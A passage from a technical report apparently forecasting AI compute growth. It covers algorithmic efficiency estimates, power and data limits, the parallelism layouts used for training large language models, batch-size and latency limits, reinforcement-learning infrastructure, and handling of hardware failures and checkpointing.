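Direct measurements of algorithmic efficiency mostly come from small models. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published training recipe and a public collection of text from each of several years between 2019 and 2025. They trained models on different combinations of recipe and text and compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

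Over six years, better data cut the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12.0 in runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP, and better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year. This estimate leaves out reinforcement learning and everything laboratories keep secret. It also may not hold for a 10²⁶ FLOP run, which uses ten million times as much compute, because the benefit of a method can grow or shrink with scale.

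The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard on fixed hardware, gives a higher figure. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes through 82 improvements. That 33-fold gain took roughly two years, an average of more than fivefold a year. It comes from using the chips better as well as from doing less arithmetic, and contestants working on one small target may find shortcuts that don't help elsewhere.

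METR used the same contest to test whether AI can make such improvements. Six models each had up to $10,000 to speed up a version that people had already optimised heavily. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while two older models made no real progress. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain, so on this task AI agents were at best competitive with people on small budgets. The result is weak evidence against METR's later finding at Anthropic, where people work with newer models, but it shows that AI working alone contributed very little as recently as this test.

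No published measurement gives a yearly rate of efficiency growth for frontier models, but there is some evidence for both 1.9-fold and fivefold growth. If compute grows threefold a year, a planner would expect to reach the 1,000-fold target in 4.0 years at the lower rate and 2.6 years at the higher one.

### Chips, power and text

Compute growth depends on the supply of chips and power. In the Llama 3 run, Meta's chips each performed about 400 trillion useful operations a second. At that speed, a 90-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs about 320,000 chips. If each draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of networking and cooling, the run needs about 450 megawatts. Developers planned to finish campuses of about 1 gigawatt for single AI companies in 2026, so one such site could power the run even with chips of that generation. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP would need about 4.5 gigawatts on the same assumptions.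 Newer chips do more work per watt and a longer run needs less power, but further tenfold increases in compute would soon require several sites or much better hardware.

A laboratory can't devote all its chips to one run, since it also needs them for customers' requests, reinforcement learning and research experiments. The experiments affect the dates because researchers find more efficient methods largely by trying them out. A shortage of chips would therefore probably slow both compute growth and efficiency growth, which the formula treats as independent.

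METR looked for limits on Anthropic's progress and found no evidence that training compute, compute for experiments, data or a lack of algorithmic progress would seriously hold the company back over the following 12 months. METR was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the individual limits changed several times as it received more information. A 12-month assessment is also of little use to an investor with commitments into the 2030s.

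Text is also scarce, and developers can't order more of it. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would use about 58 trillion tokens, nearly four times as many as Llama 3. If a developer had only Llama 3's 15.6 trillion tokens, the data term in the refitted Chinchilla law would stay at 0.031 however large the model became. With unlimited text, a well-balanced run would reach that same reducible loss at about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the developer with 15.6 trillion tokens couldn't match a larger run of that kind with any amount of compute.

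That law assumes fresh text of unchanging quality. Patel and Han measured a twelvefold gain from better collection and filtering, which let a model learn more from the same compute. Liu and Gore expect repeated text to remain useful if the number of training steps is the real constraint. Neither finding comes from a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, so the date when a shortage of text would begin to slow progress is still very uncertain.

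## How one model is trained on thousands of chips

When forecasters give a date, they assume that a cluster of the planned size will deliver the planned compute. How much it delivers depends partly on how developers divide the work among thousands of chips.

### What has to fit in memory

Training a model takes far more memory than storing it. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a report by the chipmaker Nvidia, gives these approximate amounts for a model with 405 billion parameters, the size of the largest Llama 3:

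| What the chips must hold | Bytes per parameter | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 | 810 GB |
| Gradients (the correction computed for each weight) | 4 | 1,620 GB |
| Optimiser state | 12 | 4,860 GB |
| Activations, with passages of about 8,000 tokens | – | 5,575 GB |
| Total | | 12,865 GB |

The optimiser state holds three 4-byte numbers for each weight: a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages of its past gradients. Activations are intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass reuses.

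Meta trained Llama 3 on Nvidia H100 chips, which have 80 GB of memory each. The weights alone would not fit on ten of these chips, and storing everything in the table would take 161.

That is still far fewer than 16,384 chips. *MegaTrain* (2026) describes training models with more than 100 billion parameters on a single chip, by keeping the weights in the host computer's ordinary memory and passing them through the chip one layer at a time. Developers need thousands of chips mainly to save time. At 400 trillion useful operations a second, one chip would take about 3,000 years to train the largest Llama 3.

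### Splitting the text between copies of the model

The simplest way to use more chips is data parallelism. Several copies of the model each process a different share of the batch. The copies average their gradients only once per training step and all make the same update, so they remain identical.

The averaging operation is an all-reduce, which has two phases. In the first, the reduce-scatter, each chip receives the others' values for one slice of the gradients and adds them to its own. In the second, the all-gather, each chip collects the finished slices from the others. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) shows that each chip has to receive almost two numbers for every number in its gradients, however many chips there are.

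Plain data parallelism wastes memory, because every copy of the model holds the same gradients and optimiser state. A method called ZeRO gives each chip only a slice of them. After the reduce-scatter, each chip has the complete gradients for its slice and can update those weights. The all-gather then distributes the new weights instead of gradients. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that this adds no communication.

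Fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP) slices the weights too. The chips must then collect each layer's weights before using them, usually once for the forward pass and again for the backward pass. For Llama 3, Meta sliced the gradients and optimiser state but kept the collected weights until the backward pass. This used more memory but avoided the second collection.

Meta's main layout had 128 copies of the model, each spread across 128 chips, so each chip handled about 3.2 billion parameters. Without slicing, the weights, gradients and optimiser state would have filled 57 GB of each chip's 80 GB of memory, leaving too little for activations. With slicing, they took about 7 GB.

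### Splitting the model itself

Most of the arithmetic in a layer is multiplication by large matrices of weights. Tensor parallelism cuts each matrix into pieces and puts them on different chips. Each chip computes a partial result, and the chips add these up with an all-reduce. A standard transformer needs four all-reduces per layer, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, and the next operation often can't start until the all-reduce before it finishes.

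Tensor parallelism moves much more data between chips than data parallelism does. In the Llama 3 layout, with each matrix split over eight chips, a chip had to receive about 240 GB per training step for tensor parallelism, compared with about 19 GB for averaging gradients and collecting new weights. A step took about 6.2 seconds. Meta's network between servers carried 50 GB a second to each chip, so communication for tensor parallelism across servers would have taken almost 5 of those seconds. Meta therefore kept each group of eight inside one server, where Nvidia's NVLink connections are much faster. Even within a server, splitting the matrices loses some speed. In *Megatron-LM* (2019), an early demonstration, a model with 8.3 billion parameters on eight chips ran at 77% of the ideal speed.

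Cutting the matrices too finely also leaves the chips idle while they wait for data, because the chips calculate much faster than they read their own memory. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph work out that an H100 can do about 299 multiply-add operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Square matrices of 8-bit numbers therefore need to be at least about 900 numbers wide to keep the chip busy.

Context parallelism divides long passages instead. Each chip handles some of the passage's tokens, but processing them also requires data from earlier tokens held by other chips, so the chips exchange that data. Meta used this method when it lengthened Llama 3's passages from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens. It spread each passage over 16 chips, so each chip again handled 8,192 tokens. Later tokens take more work to process because more tokens come before them, so Meta gave each chip one part from near the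 start and one from near the end to keep the work about equal.

### The idle time of a pipeline

Pipeline parallelism divides a model's layers into stages on different chips, and each stage passes its results to the next. This needs little communication, because the chips send only the activations at the boundaries between stages. But the last stage can't start until the first tokens have gone through all the others, and the first stage then has to wait for the backward pass to reach it.

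Developers shorten the wait by dividing each copy's share of the batch into m microbatches. Suppose there are N stages, and each takes one unit of time per microbatch. The last stage waits N − 1 units for the first microbatch and then works for m units. The same happens in reverse on the backward pass. The idle fraction is therefore

(N − 1) / (N − 1 + m)

Interleaving reduces it further. Each chip takes V separate groups of layers instead of one continuous block, so each group is smaller and the first results reach the last chip sooner. In the formula, m becomes V × m. The price is V times as many transfers between chips. With 16 stages, as in Llama 3, the idle fractions are:

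| Microbatches per copy | No interleaving | Eight groups of layers per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 48% | 10% |
| 32 | 32% | 6% |
| 64 | 19% | 3% |

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* doesn't give V, but Meta's model has 126 layers, which allows at most eight groups per chip. On 8,192 chips, each copy of the model processed 32 passages per step, and utilisation was 43%. On 16,384 chips there were twice as many copies, so each processed 16 passages, and utilisation fell to 41%. If each passage was one microbatch and V was eight, the longer idle time alone would account for a fall of that size.

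Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021) found in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* that their interleaved schedule could raise throughput by more than 10%. They ran training steps for a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 chips at 52% of peak speed. A later schedule can remove the idle time altogether by postponing the calculation of weight gradients, which no other stage needs right away, and fitting it into the gaps. It requires at least 2N − 1 microbatches and about twice the memory for activations.

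Filling the pipeline matters more than most other layout choices. In tests on mixture-of-experts models, *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found that utilisation varied up to 3.1-fold between layouts, and that the number of microbatches per stage explained almost all of the difference. Gains levelled off at about four per stage.

### Experts on different chips

Mixture-of-experts models are harder to split across chips. DeepSeek-V3 has 685 billion parameters, including a module that predicts extra tokens, but uses only 37 billion for each token. Storing all 685 billion takes many chips, and those chips are harder to keep busy because each token requires relatively little computation.

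Expert parallelism puts different experts on different chips. At each layer with experts, every chip sends its tokens to the chips that hold the experts chosen for them, then gets the results back, in an exchange called an all-to-all. Across several servers, an unoptimised exchange can take up to 60% of training time, according to Nvidia. Some chips may also receive more tokens than others, which delays the rest. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* found that expert parallelism helped within one server but hurt when it extended beyond that.

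Developers can hide much of this communication by overlapping it with calculation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes processing the experts in small groups, so that a chip calculates for one group while tokens for the next are still arriving. For its larger model, each GB per second of bandwidth can hide the communication for 6.1 trillion operations a second. An H100 running at its 8-bit peak of about 2,000 trillion operations a second would therefore need about 325 GB per second, more than six times what Meta's network between servers provided. Bandwidth beyond that brings little benefit.

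### Published layouts

Large runs combine several of these methods. This table compares Llama 3 with a test by ByteDance using its MegaScale system, and with two layouts for DeepSeek-V3 that Nvidia published in 2026:

| | Llama 3 405B | MegaScale 175B | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 16,384 H100 | 12,288 Ampere | 1,024 H100 | 256 GB200 |
| Pieces per matrix (tensor) | 8 | 8 | 2, attention layers only | 1 |
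| Pipeline stages | 16 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Copies (data) | 128 | 192 | 64 | 64 |
| Chips sharing the experts | – | – | 64 | 64 |
| Tokens per chip per step | 1,024 | 1,024 | 32,768 | 131,072 |
| Useful operations per chip per second | 400 trillion | 176 trillion | 368 trillion | 1,048 trillion |

For DeepSeek-V3, the number of copies applies to the attention layers. The same chips form different groups for the expert layers.

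Meta arranged the methods across its network by how much communication each needs. Tensor parallelism stayed inside a server, context and pipeline parallelism covered longer distances, and data parallelism covered the longest, because chips can exchange gradients and fetch weights during other calculations. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta extended this ordering to several buildings. Messages between buildings took 30 times as long to arrive as messages within a rack, so Meta kept each copy of the model, which was spread over thousands of chips, within one building and sent only gradients between buildings.

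MegaScale reached 55% utilisation, compared with 41% for Llama 3. It had half as many pipeline stages and up to twice as many microbatches per copy, so by the formula its pipeline would have been idle about 4% of the time. Jiang and colleagues at ByteDance also changed the model to make it easier to run in parallel, and their chips were slower, so they depended less on the network. When they went from 3,072 to 12,288 chips with the same batch size, utilisation fell from 59% to 55%, so four times the chips gave 3.7 times the speed.

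The layout for training DeepSeek-V3 depends heavily on the hardware. On H100s, the 64 chips sharing the experts span eight servers, and a standard all-to-all exchange would take nearly half of each step. Nvidia used faster software and overlapped the exchange with calculation. On the newer GB200 system, NVLink connects 72 chips, so all 64 fit within the fast network and the overlap became unnecessary. The GB200 also has 192 GB of memory per chip, which allowed a shorter pipeline. The main bottleneck then became the ordinary processors, which couldn't issue instructions fast enough to keep up with the chips.

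These last two layouts come from benchmarks run under favourable conditions rather than from complete training runs. Nvidia forced the router to send the same number of tokens to every expert, and each chip had at least 32 times as many tokens per step as in the Llama 3 run. A developer who used ten thousand chips with the same batch would get less computation from each one. Utilisation also depends on which peak speed it is measured against. The H100's 368 trillion operations a second are about 37% of its 16-bit peak but 18% of its 8-bit peak, and the benchmark mostly used 8-bit arithmetic.

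In all these layouts, the slowest chip limits the speed of the whole run. Jiang and colleagues found a few machines that took about 10% longer than the others to do the same calculation, and removing them raised utilisation by 0.7 points. In *MCCL*, Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues (2026) simulated exchanges among 16 chips and weakened one chip's connection. The whole exchange slowed to the speed of that connection because the software followed a schedule planned for links that were all working normally.

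### How large a batch can be

If Meta had used four times as many chips (65,536) for the same batch, each copy of the model would have had four passages per step instead of 16, and a step would ideally have taken 1.6 seconds instead of 6.2. But each chip would still have had to receive about 19 GB for data parallelism, which takes 0.4 seconds at full network speed, and the pipeline would have been idle at least 32% of the time. A batch four times as large would avoid both problems, if the model could learn equally well from it.

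Whether it can depends on noise. The gradients from a small batch are a rough estimate of the best direction for the update. Doubling the batch makes the estimate better, so the developer can take larger steps and needs about half as many. Once the estimate is good, more text adds little. A formula by McCandlish and colleagues from 2018 describes the improvement in loss from one step:

ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + b₀/b)

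Here b is the batch size in tokens, ΔL_max is the improvement per step from an unlimited batch, and b₀ is the critical batch size. When b equals b₀, each step achieves half the possible improvement, so the run needs twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of tokens. Quadrupling the batch from there cuts steps by only 38%, while tokens, and therefore compute, increase 2.5-fold.

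Researchers disagree about how quickly the critical batch size grows. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph argue that a better model needs more text to reveal its remaining errors, and estimate that the critical size grows as C^(1/6), where C is training compute. They also cite DeepSeek's measurements, which suggest C^0.33. *Power Lines* (2025) quotes an earlier fit, from a model with 302 million parameters, in which the critical size grows as D^0.47, where D is the number of training tokens, and hardly depends on model size. If tokens grow as the square root of compute, that is about C^0.23. With 100 times the compute, the critical batch size would be 2.2 times as large by the first estimate, 4.6 times by DeepSeek's and 3 times by the earlier fit, but finishing in the same time would take 100 times as many chips of the same speed.

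For Llama 3's 15.6 trillion tokens, the 302-million-parameter fit gives a critical batch size of about 36 million tokens, roughly twice the 16.8 million that Meta used. This estimate is a long extrapolation, and the critical size also depends on the training method. For a run of 10.4 billion tokens, the fit gives 1.2 million tokens. But *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) used a different method for a run of that length and found that larger batches barely affected the best loss, which varied by only 0.001 for batches between 256,000 and 1 million tokens, and by 0.004 at 2 million. MegaScale's developers found that a different optimiser let them quadruple the batch size for a 13-billion-parameter model and still reach the same loss.

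### Where bandwidth and latency would stop a run

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph combined these constraints in a simulation that searches for the fastest layout for a run of a given size. For standard models on H100s, they found that a three-month run could reach about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, some 500 times the largest Llama 3 run, before utilisation fell below 80% of what one chip can sustain alone. In larger runs, chips would spend more of their time waiting for data. A developer could still train a larger model, but would get less from each additional chip.

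Latency, the minimum delay of each operation, sets a firmer limit. Starting a matrix multiplication and exchanging the results takes about 9 microseconds, however many chips share the work. With 100 layers and four such operations in each, a training step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so at most about 2.2 billion steps fit into three months. At 4 million tokens per step and 20 tokens per parameter, a run of that length would process almost 9 × 10¹⁵ tokens and use about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Under these assumptions, no number of chips could complete a larger run in time.

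The estimates are very sensitive to the assumptions. The largest possible run is proportional to the square of the batch size and the square of the training time, and inversely proportional to the square of the number of layers. Training for six months instead of three would quadruple the limit. Replacing the cautious growth rate for the batch size with DeepSeek's would raise the limit set by data movement from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider rather optimistic. The simulation also makes the limits too high by assuming that no chip fails and that every expert receives the same number of tokens.

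Better networks would help, but the simulation suggests they have to improve in more than one way:

| Hardware | Largest efficient run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| H100 servers as sold | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| All delays cut to a tenth | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| NVLink speed between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Both | 5 × 10³¹ |

The 72-chip NVLink systems are a step towards the third row. But faster chips also need data delivered faster, and Nvidia increased arithmetic speed more than network speed between the A100 and the newer H100, so the simulated limit was slightly lower for the H100. Changes to the models could matter more than changes to the chips or the network. Wide models with few layers are easier to spread over many chips, but the superposition research described earlier found that the largest models have mostly been growing deeper.

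These limits are still distant for most planners. A developer that uses 10²⁶ FLOP now and triples its compute every year would reach 2 × 10²⁸ in almost five years. Under the same assumptions as the earlier power estimates, that run would need about 6.4 million H100s and 9 gigawatts. Money and electricity will probably run short before bandwidth does. Nobody has tested the simulation near this scale, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

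### Reinforcement learning runs

In pretraining, the text exists before the run starts, and every chip does much the same work. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training material, so the cluster does two different jobs, generating attempts at tasks and updating the weights. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2025) report in *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* that generation takes about 80% of the time for reasoning tasks and 50% for tasks that involve tool use.

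Generation uses the chips inefficiently because they have to read the model's weights from memory for each token it writes. Several attempts can share one reading, but with 8-bit weights, an H100 needs roughly 300 attempts in progress at once to make full use of its arithmetic capacity. When only ten remain, it uses at most about 3% of that capacity.

This happens often because attempts vary in length. Nvidia reports that the average attempt in a small batch is often only a quarter to half as long as the longest. In a synchronous system, where the same chips first generate and then train, training can't start until the last attempt finishes. If the average attempt is a quarter as long as the longest, the average place in the batch is empty for three quarters of the generation phase. The chips must also move the training data out of memory to make room for generation, then bring it back afterwards.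 DeepSeek's method of processing experts in small groups made generation up to 1.96 times as fast in such cases, but it can't remove the wait.

An asynchronous system uses separate chips for the two jobs. The generating chips start new attempts as soon as old ones finish, and the training chips use whatever attempts are ready. Some of those attempts come from a slightly older version of the model, although standard algorithms are designed for attempts from the current one. Developers therefore limit how old an attempt may be and accept a small loss of accuracy. A third design, which Chen and colleagues call semi-synchronous, adds dedicated generating chips to a group that alternates between the jobs, so that the training chips aren't idle when attempts are scarce.

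Separate groups of chips have to keep their weights synchronized. A model with 405 billion parameters takes up 810 GB, which would take 16 seconds to send over a single 50 GB-per-second connection. In the usual method, one chip in each group collects the weights and sends them on, so the delay grows with the number of recipients. Chen and colleagues instead let many pairs of chips transfer weights at once, and generating chips that already have the new version pass it on to others. A reinforcement learning step can last minutes or hours, so a transfer of several seconds adds relatively little time.

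Training and generation also use different software, which can compute slightly different results from identical weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny difference may send a token to a different expert, so the calculation in training no longer matches the one that produced the attempt the model is meant to learn from. DeepSeek wrote its software so that a token gives exactly the same result wherever it appears in a batch, and aligned the calculations used in training and generation.

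Estimating a reinforcement learning run's compute from its chip-hours and a pretraining run's utilisation will probably give too high a figure. Adding chips also may not make the run much faster. If an attempt takes 100,000 tokens and the model writes 50 tokens a second, the attempt takes 33 minutes on a cluster of any size, and a synchronous run with 1,000 updates would need at least 23 days. Asynchronous training can overlap many such attempts, but only to the extent that the model can still learn from old ones.

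## Hardware failures and lost training time

In a standard training run, a single broken chip stops all the others, because the copies of the model can't average their gradients without its contribution. The broken chip may also have held slices of the optimiser state that exist nowhere else in the cluster. The usual communication software fixes the list of participating chips when the job starts, so the rest can't continue without the broken one. They wait until a time limit expires, which is ten minutes by default with Nvidia's library. Then the job restarts from its last checkpoint and repeats the steps completed since then.

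### From one chip to 100,000

Suppose each chip fails once every m hours on average, counting its share of faults in servers, network and software, and that failures are independent. N chips then produce N/m failures an hour, so the average time between failures for the whole job is

M = m / N

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta's run on about 16,000 GPUs had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every 3.1 hours. That makes m about 51,000 hours, or nearly six years. Salpekar and colleagues at Meta later estimated a failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs, which makes m 30,000 hours.

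| GPUs | Time between failures at the Llama 3 rate | At Meta's later estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 51 hours | 30 hours |
| 16,000 | 3.2 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 18 minutes |

Dividing by N is safe enough, but m varies a lot between clusters. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta figure of 7.9 hours between failures for a job with 1,024 GPUs, far worse than either column. A recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs did much better, with 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. At eight GPUs per server, m is about 83,000 hours, so a cluster of 100,000 such GPUs would have a failure every 50 minutes instead of every 18. Part of the variation probably comes from how thoroughly operators have removed bad machines.

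For a fixed amount of compute, using more chips doesn't by itself cause more failures. Training the largest Llama 3 model takes about 26 million GPU-hours at the speed of Meta's chips. At Llama 3's failure rate, about 520 failures will occur in that time, whether the developer uses 1,000 GPUs for three years or 100,000 for 11 days. But each failure stops the whole cluster, so a ten-minute stop wastes 167 GPU-hours on 1,000 GPUs and about 16,700 on 100,000.

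### When to save a checkpoint

A failure destroys the work done since the last checkpoint, which on average is half the interval between checkpoints. Saving more often reduces that loss, but each save also takes time. If a save pauses training for a time s, and the interval is T, the share of time lost is roughly

s/T + T/(2M)

This is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives the best interval:

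T = √(2sM)

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) applies this rule, known as the Young/Daly model, to a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs that trained a model with 102 billion parameters. A save took about 18 seconds, and training stopped abnormally once every 56.2 hours, or 202,320 seconds. The best interval was therefore √(2 × 18 × 202,320), about 2,700 seconds or 45 minutes. For most of the run, the operators saved every 133.5 minutes. By the formula, they lost 2.2% of their time instead of 1.3%, so an interval three times too long did little harm. Loading the checkpoint and data after a restart took another 33 minutes on average, which was about 1% more of their time regardless of the interval.

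With 100,000 GPUs and a failure every 18 minutes, the best interval between 18-second saves would be 3.3 minutes, and saving and repeated work would take up 18% of the time even before restarts. Developers of large runs therefore need saves that pause training much more briefly. ByteRobust, ByteDance's system for managing training runs, copies each chip's state into the ordinary memory of its own server and of another server while the network is idle. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a save paused training for at most 0.04 seconds in tests on up to 16,384 GPUs. With a pause that short, the best interval at 100,000 GPUs would be about 9 seconds. Meta's training steps at that scale take about 20 seconds, so a developer could save after every step and lose almost no finished work.

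Restarting then accounts for most of the lost time. *FFTrainer* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cut recovery on a 128-GPU cluster from about 1,000 seconds to 29, partly by loading the model while the network connections were still being rebuilt. Larger clusters have many more connections to rebuild. At Meta, rebuilding them took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000.

### Goodput and utilisation

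Goodput is the share of reserved cluster time spent on training steps that are kept. If a cluster is reserved for 100 hours and spends 4 hours restarting, 1 hour saving and 3 hours on steps that it later has to repeat, its goodput is 92%. Utilisation measures only the chips' speed while a step is running, as a percentage of their peak speed. The compute a cluster delivers is its peak speed multiplied by the reserved time, goodput and utilisation.

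For the largest Llama 3 model, utilisation was about 41% and effective training time was above 90%. If effective training time had been exactly 90%, the cluster would have delivered 37% of its peak over the whole period, and a run that needed 67 days without interruptions would have taken 74.

Meta and ByteDance report effective training time, which is the share of elapsed time in which the job makes useful progress. It equals goodput as long as either all the chips are working or none are. If a job continues with some chips missing, goodput also counts the missing chips' time as lost.

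A developer may accept lower goodput to get higher utilisation. During two ByteDance runs, engineers repeatedly stopped training to install faster code. The restarts took very little time, and by the end utilisation was 1.25 times its starting level in one run and 1.58 times in the other. Debugging can also lower goodput when no hardware has failed. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), about 4.5% of the steps Google computed for that model were replays or rollbacks made while debugging it.

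### What breaks

Besides the 419 unexpected interruptions, the Llama 3 run had 47 planned ones, for reasons such as firmware upgrades and changes to the data. If effective training time was above 90%, the average interruption cost less than 17 minutes. Automated tools handled nearly all of them, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times. The causes were quite different in Meta's later job on 32,000 GPUs:

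| Cause of unexpected interruption | Llama 3, 2024 | Later job |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU (excluding memory) | 148 (35%) | 50 (7%) |
| GPU main memory | 72 (17%) | 155 (23%) |
| Software bugs | 54 (13%) | 48 (7%) |
| Network switches and cables | 35 (8%) | 36 (5%) |
| Host maintenance | 32 (8%) | 42 (6%) |
| Devices on a server's internal connections | negligible | 122 (18%) |
| Silent data corruption (later count includes other numerical errors) | 6 (1%) | 37 (5%) |
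| All causes, including those not listed | 419 | 678 |

After Meta dealt with specific GPU faults and removed malfunctioning GPUs, memory became the main problem. A single firmware bug in the storage drives caused many of the failures in internal devices. The later job still achieved an effective training time of 95% to 97%, so synchronous training was workable at 32,000 GPUs.

ByteDance kept training productive for up to 97% of the time on 9,600 GPUs. Its ByteRobust system resolved 175 incidents in a three-month run of a model with more than 70 billion parameters, and 125 in a one-month run of a mixture-of-experts model with more than 200 billion. The second run needed more custom code, which led to more rollbacks and manual restarts. Across hundreds of thousands of jobs of all sizes on the company's training platform, the system identified 38,236 failures with clear error messages and 5,948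 without them in three months.

The system saves time by replacing suspect machines before anyone knows exactly what is wrong. When a job hangs, it compares the functions that each machine's programs are executing. Most healthy machines show the same pattern, so the system looks for the group to which the exceptions all belong and removes every machine in it. This may remove eight machines when only one or two are faulty, which matters little in a cluster of 1,200. Replacements wait with their software already loaded. There are enough spares to cover 99% of the simultaneous failures expected from past rates, which required only four machines for a job using 1,024. If replacing machines doesn't help, the system returns to an earlier version of the engineers' code in case a recent change caused the problem.

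### Restarting one copy of the model

At 100,000 GPUs, Meta needed more than faster restarts. A synchronous restart took up to 10 minutes even with spare machines ready. With a failure every 18 minutes, restarts that long would leave only 8 of every 18 minutes for training, or 44% effective training time.

Salpekar and colleagues' solution, fault-tolerant HSDP, confines the restart to one copy of the model. Their test ran 12 copies on 98,000 GPUs, with 8,192 GPUs per copy. When a GPU breaks, its copy stops responding. The other copies detect this, drop that copy from the gradient exchange and continue. This required new communication software that can change the list of participants during a run. The failure may have interrupted an exchange, so the GPUs within each surviving copy check whether they all completed it. If they did, that copy applies the update. Otherwise it repeats the step.

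Meanwhile, the broken copy gets replacement chips and restarts. To rejoin at step 100, it fetches a healthy copy's weights and optimiser state from the end of step 99 while the other copies compute step 100. At the end of that step, it contributes a gradient of zero. It then receives the same summed gradient as the other copies and applies the same update, so all 12 start step 101 with identical weights.

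Salpekar and colleagues calculate an effective training time of 80% with this method. They assume that each failure stops the whole cluster for 3 minutes, after which 11 of the 12 copies work for 7 minutes and all 12 for the remaining 8:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%

This figure is an estimate from one test, in which the team deliberately stopped a single copy, not a record of a long run. Recovery in the test also took longer than the formula assumes. The cluster stalled for about 3 minutes when the copy failed and another 100 seconds when it rejoined. With both stalls included, the same calculation gives about 72%. Half of the first stall came from a software bug and a feature that prevents sudden changes in power use, which can reach tens of megawatts when thousands of GPUs stop together. Meta had found fixes for both, which should bring the total stall close to 3 minutes, but had not yet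 repeated the test.

Nearly all of the remaining loss comes from the time when every copy is stalled, and running one copy short adds only about 3 percentage points. Using more, smaller copies would therefore gain little, and each copy would have to fit a full set of weights and optimiser state into fewer chips. Meta settled on 10 to 20 copies.

Running with a missing copy of the model makes the batch smaller, which could affect learning. The team tested this on 256 GPUs with mixture-of-experts models that had 3 billion active parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens of text. Missing copies made the loss fluctuate but made no visible difference by the end, even when three were missing at a time for thousands of steps. Applying this result to a model with trillions of parameters is an extrapolation.

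### Letting the copies drift apart

Google's Gemini 2.5 run also continued with fewer chips after a local failure. Reconfiguring took tens of seconds, compared with 10 minutes or more to wait for replacements, and training then ran at about 97% of full speed. But every chip still had to pause during the reconfiguration. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (April 2026), by Google researchers, describes a way to avoid that pause.

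The method divides the cluster into groups called learners. Each learner has its own copy of the model, trains on its own share of the text, and updates its weights without waiting for the others. A separate program, the syncer, runs on ordinary processors and keeps the copies from drifting too far apart. It divides the model into 24 fragments and merges one per step, so each fragment is merged every 24 steps. For each merge, the syncer calculates how much each available learner has changed the fragment's weights since that fragment was last merged, averages these changes, and uses the result to update a shared version of the fragment. The learners keep training in the meantime and replace their own version of the fragment when the updated one arrives.

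The syncer needs only one learner to respond. It waits briefly for others if there is time, and gives more weight to learners that have processed more text. A broken learner drops out of the average and later copies its state from a healthy one.

The team estimated goodput with simulated failures, assuming that each chip fails once a year on average:

| Method | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
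|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, must wait for replacements | 72% | 38% | 27% | 18% |
| Synchronous, can continue with fewer chips | 88% | 69% | 58% | 40% |
| Decoupled, 8 learners | 98% | 94% | 88% | 80% |
| Decoupled, 16 learners | 99% | 96% | 93% | 86% |

All of these figures are simulated, and the real experiments used only thousands of chips. Each of eight learners has the failure rate of a cluster an eighth the size, so eight learners on 1.2 million chips do as well as a single synchronous group on 150,000. The simulation also assumes a high failure rate. At Meta's estimated rate for 100,000 GPUs, a chip fails once every 3.4 years, so about 500,000 such chips would produce as many failures as the simulation's 150,000.

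The team applied the simulated failures to real training runs to measure the effect on model quality. With failures at the rate for 1.2 million chips, a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks with eight learners and 69.7 with synchronous training. On image benchmarks, it scored 58.6 with eight learners and 59.4 with synchronous training. These differences are about as large as those between runs with different failure rates, so they don't clearly show that using eight learners lowers quality.

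A small difference could still exist, since even a 0.2% change in loss can be equivalent to a tenth of a run's compute, and the benchmark averages may be too noisy to reveal it. The largest model tested had 9 billion parameters. The results also depend on how long the system waits before merging. On a mixture of faster and slower chips, merging as soon as one learner responded cut the average image score from 37.6 to 25.7, and waiting briefly for the others restored it to 37.0.

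### Slow machines

Some faults cause no error message. A machine that overheats or has a poor network connection may keep working, but more slowly, which slows the whole run. Lablup cites two studies of such delays. In one, slow components affected 59% of jobs with 512 to 1,024 GPUs, and the jobs took 35% longer on average. In the other, delays affected 42.5% of jobs and wasted 10.4% of all GPU-hours, but the main causes were unevenly divided work and software pauses, which replacing hardware would not have fixed.

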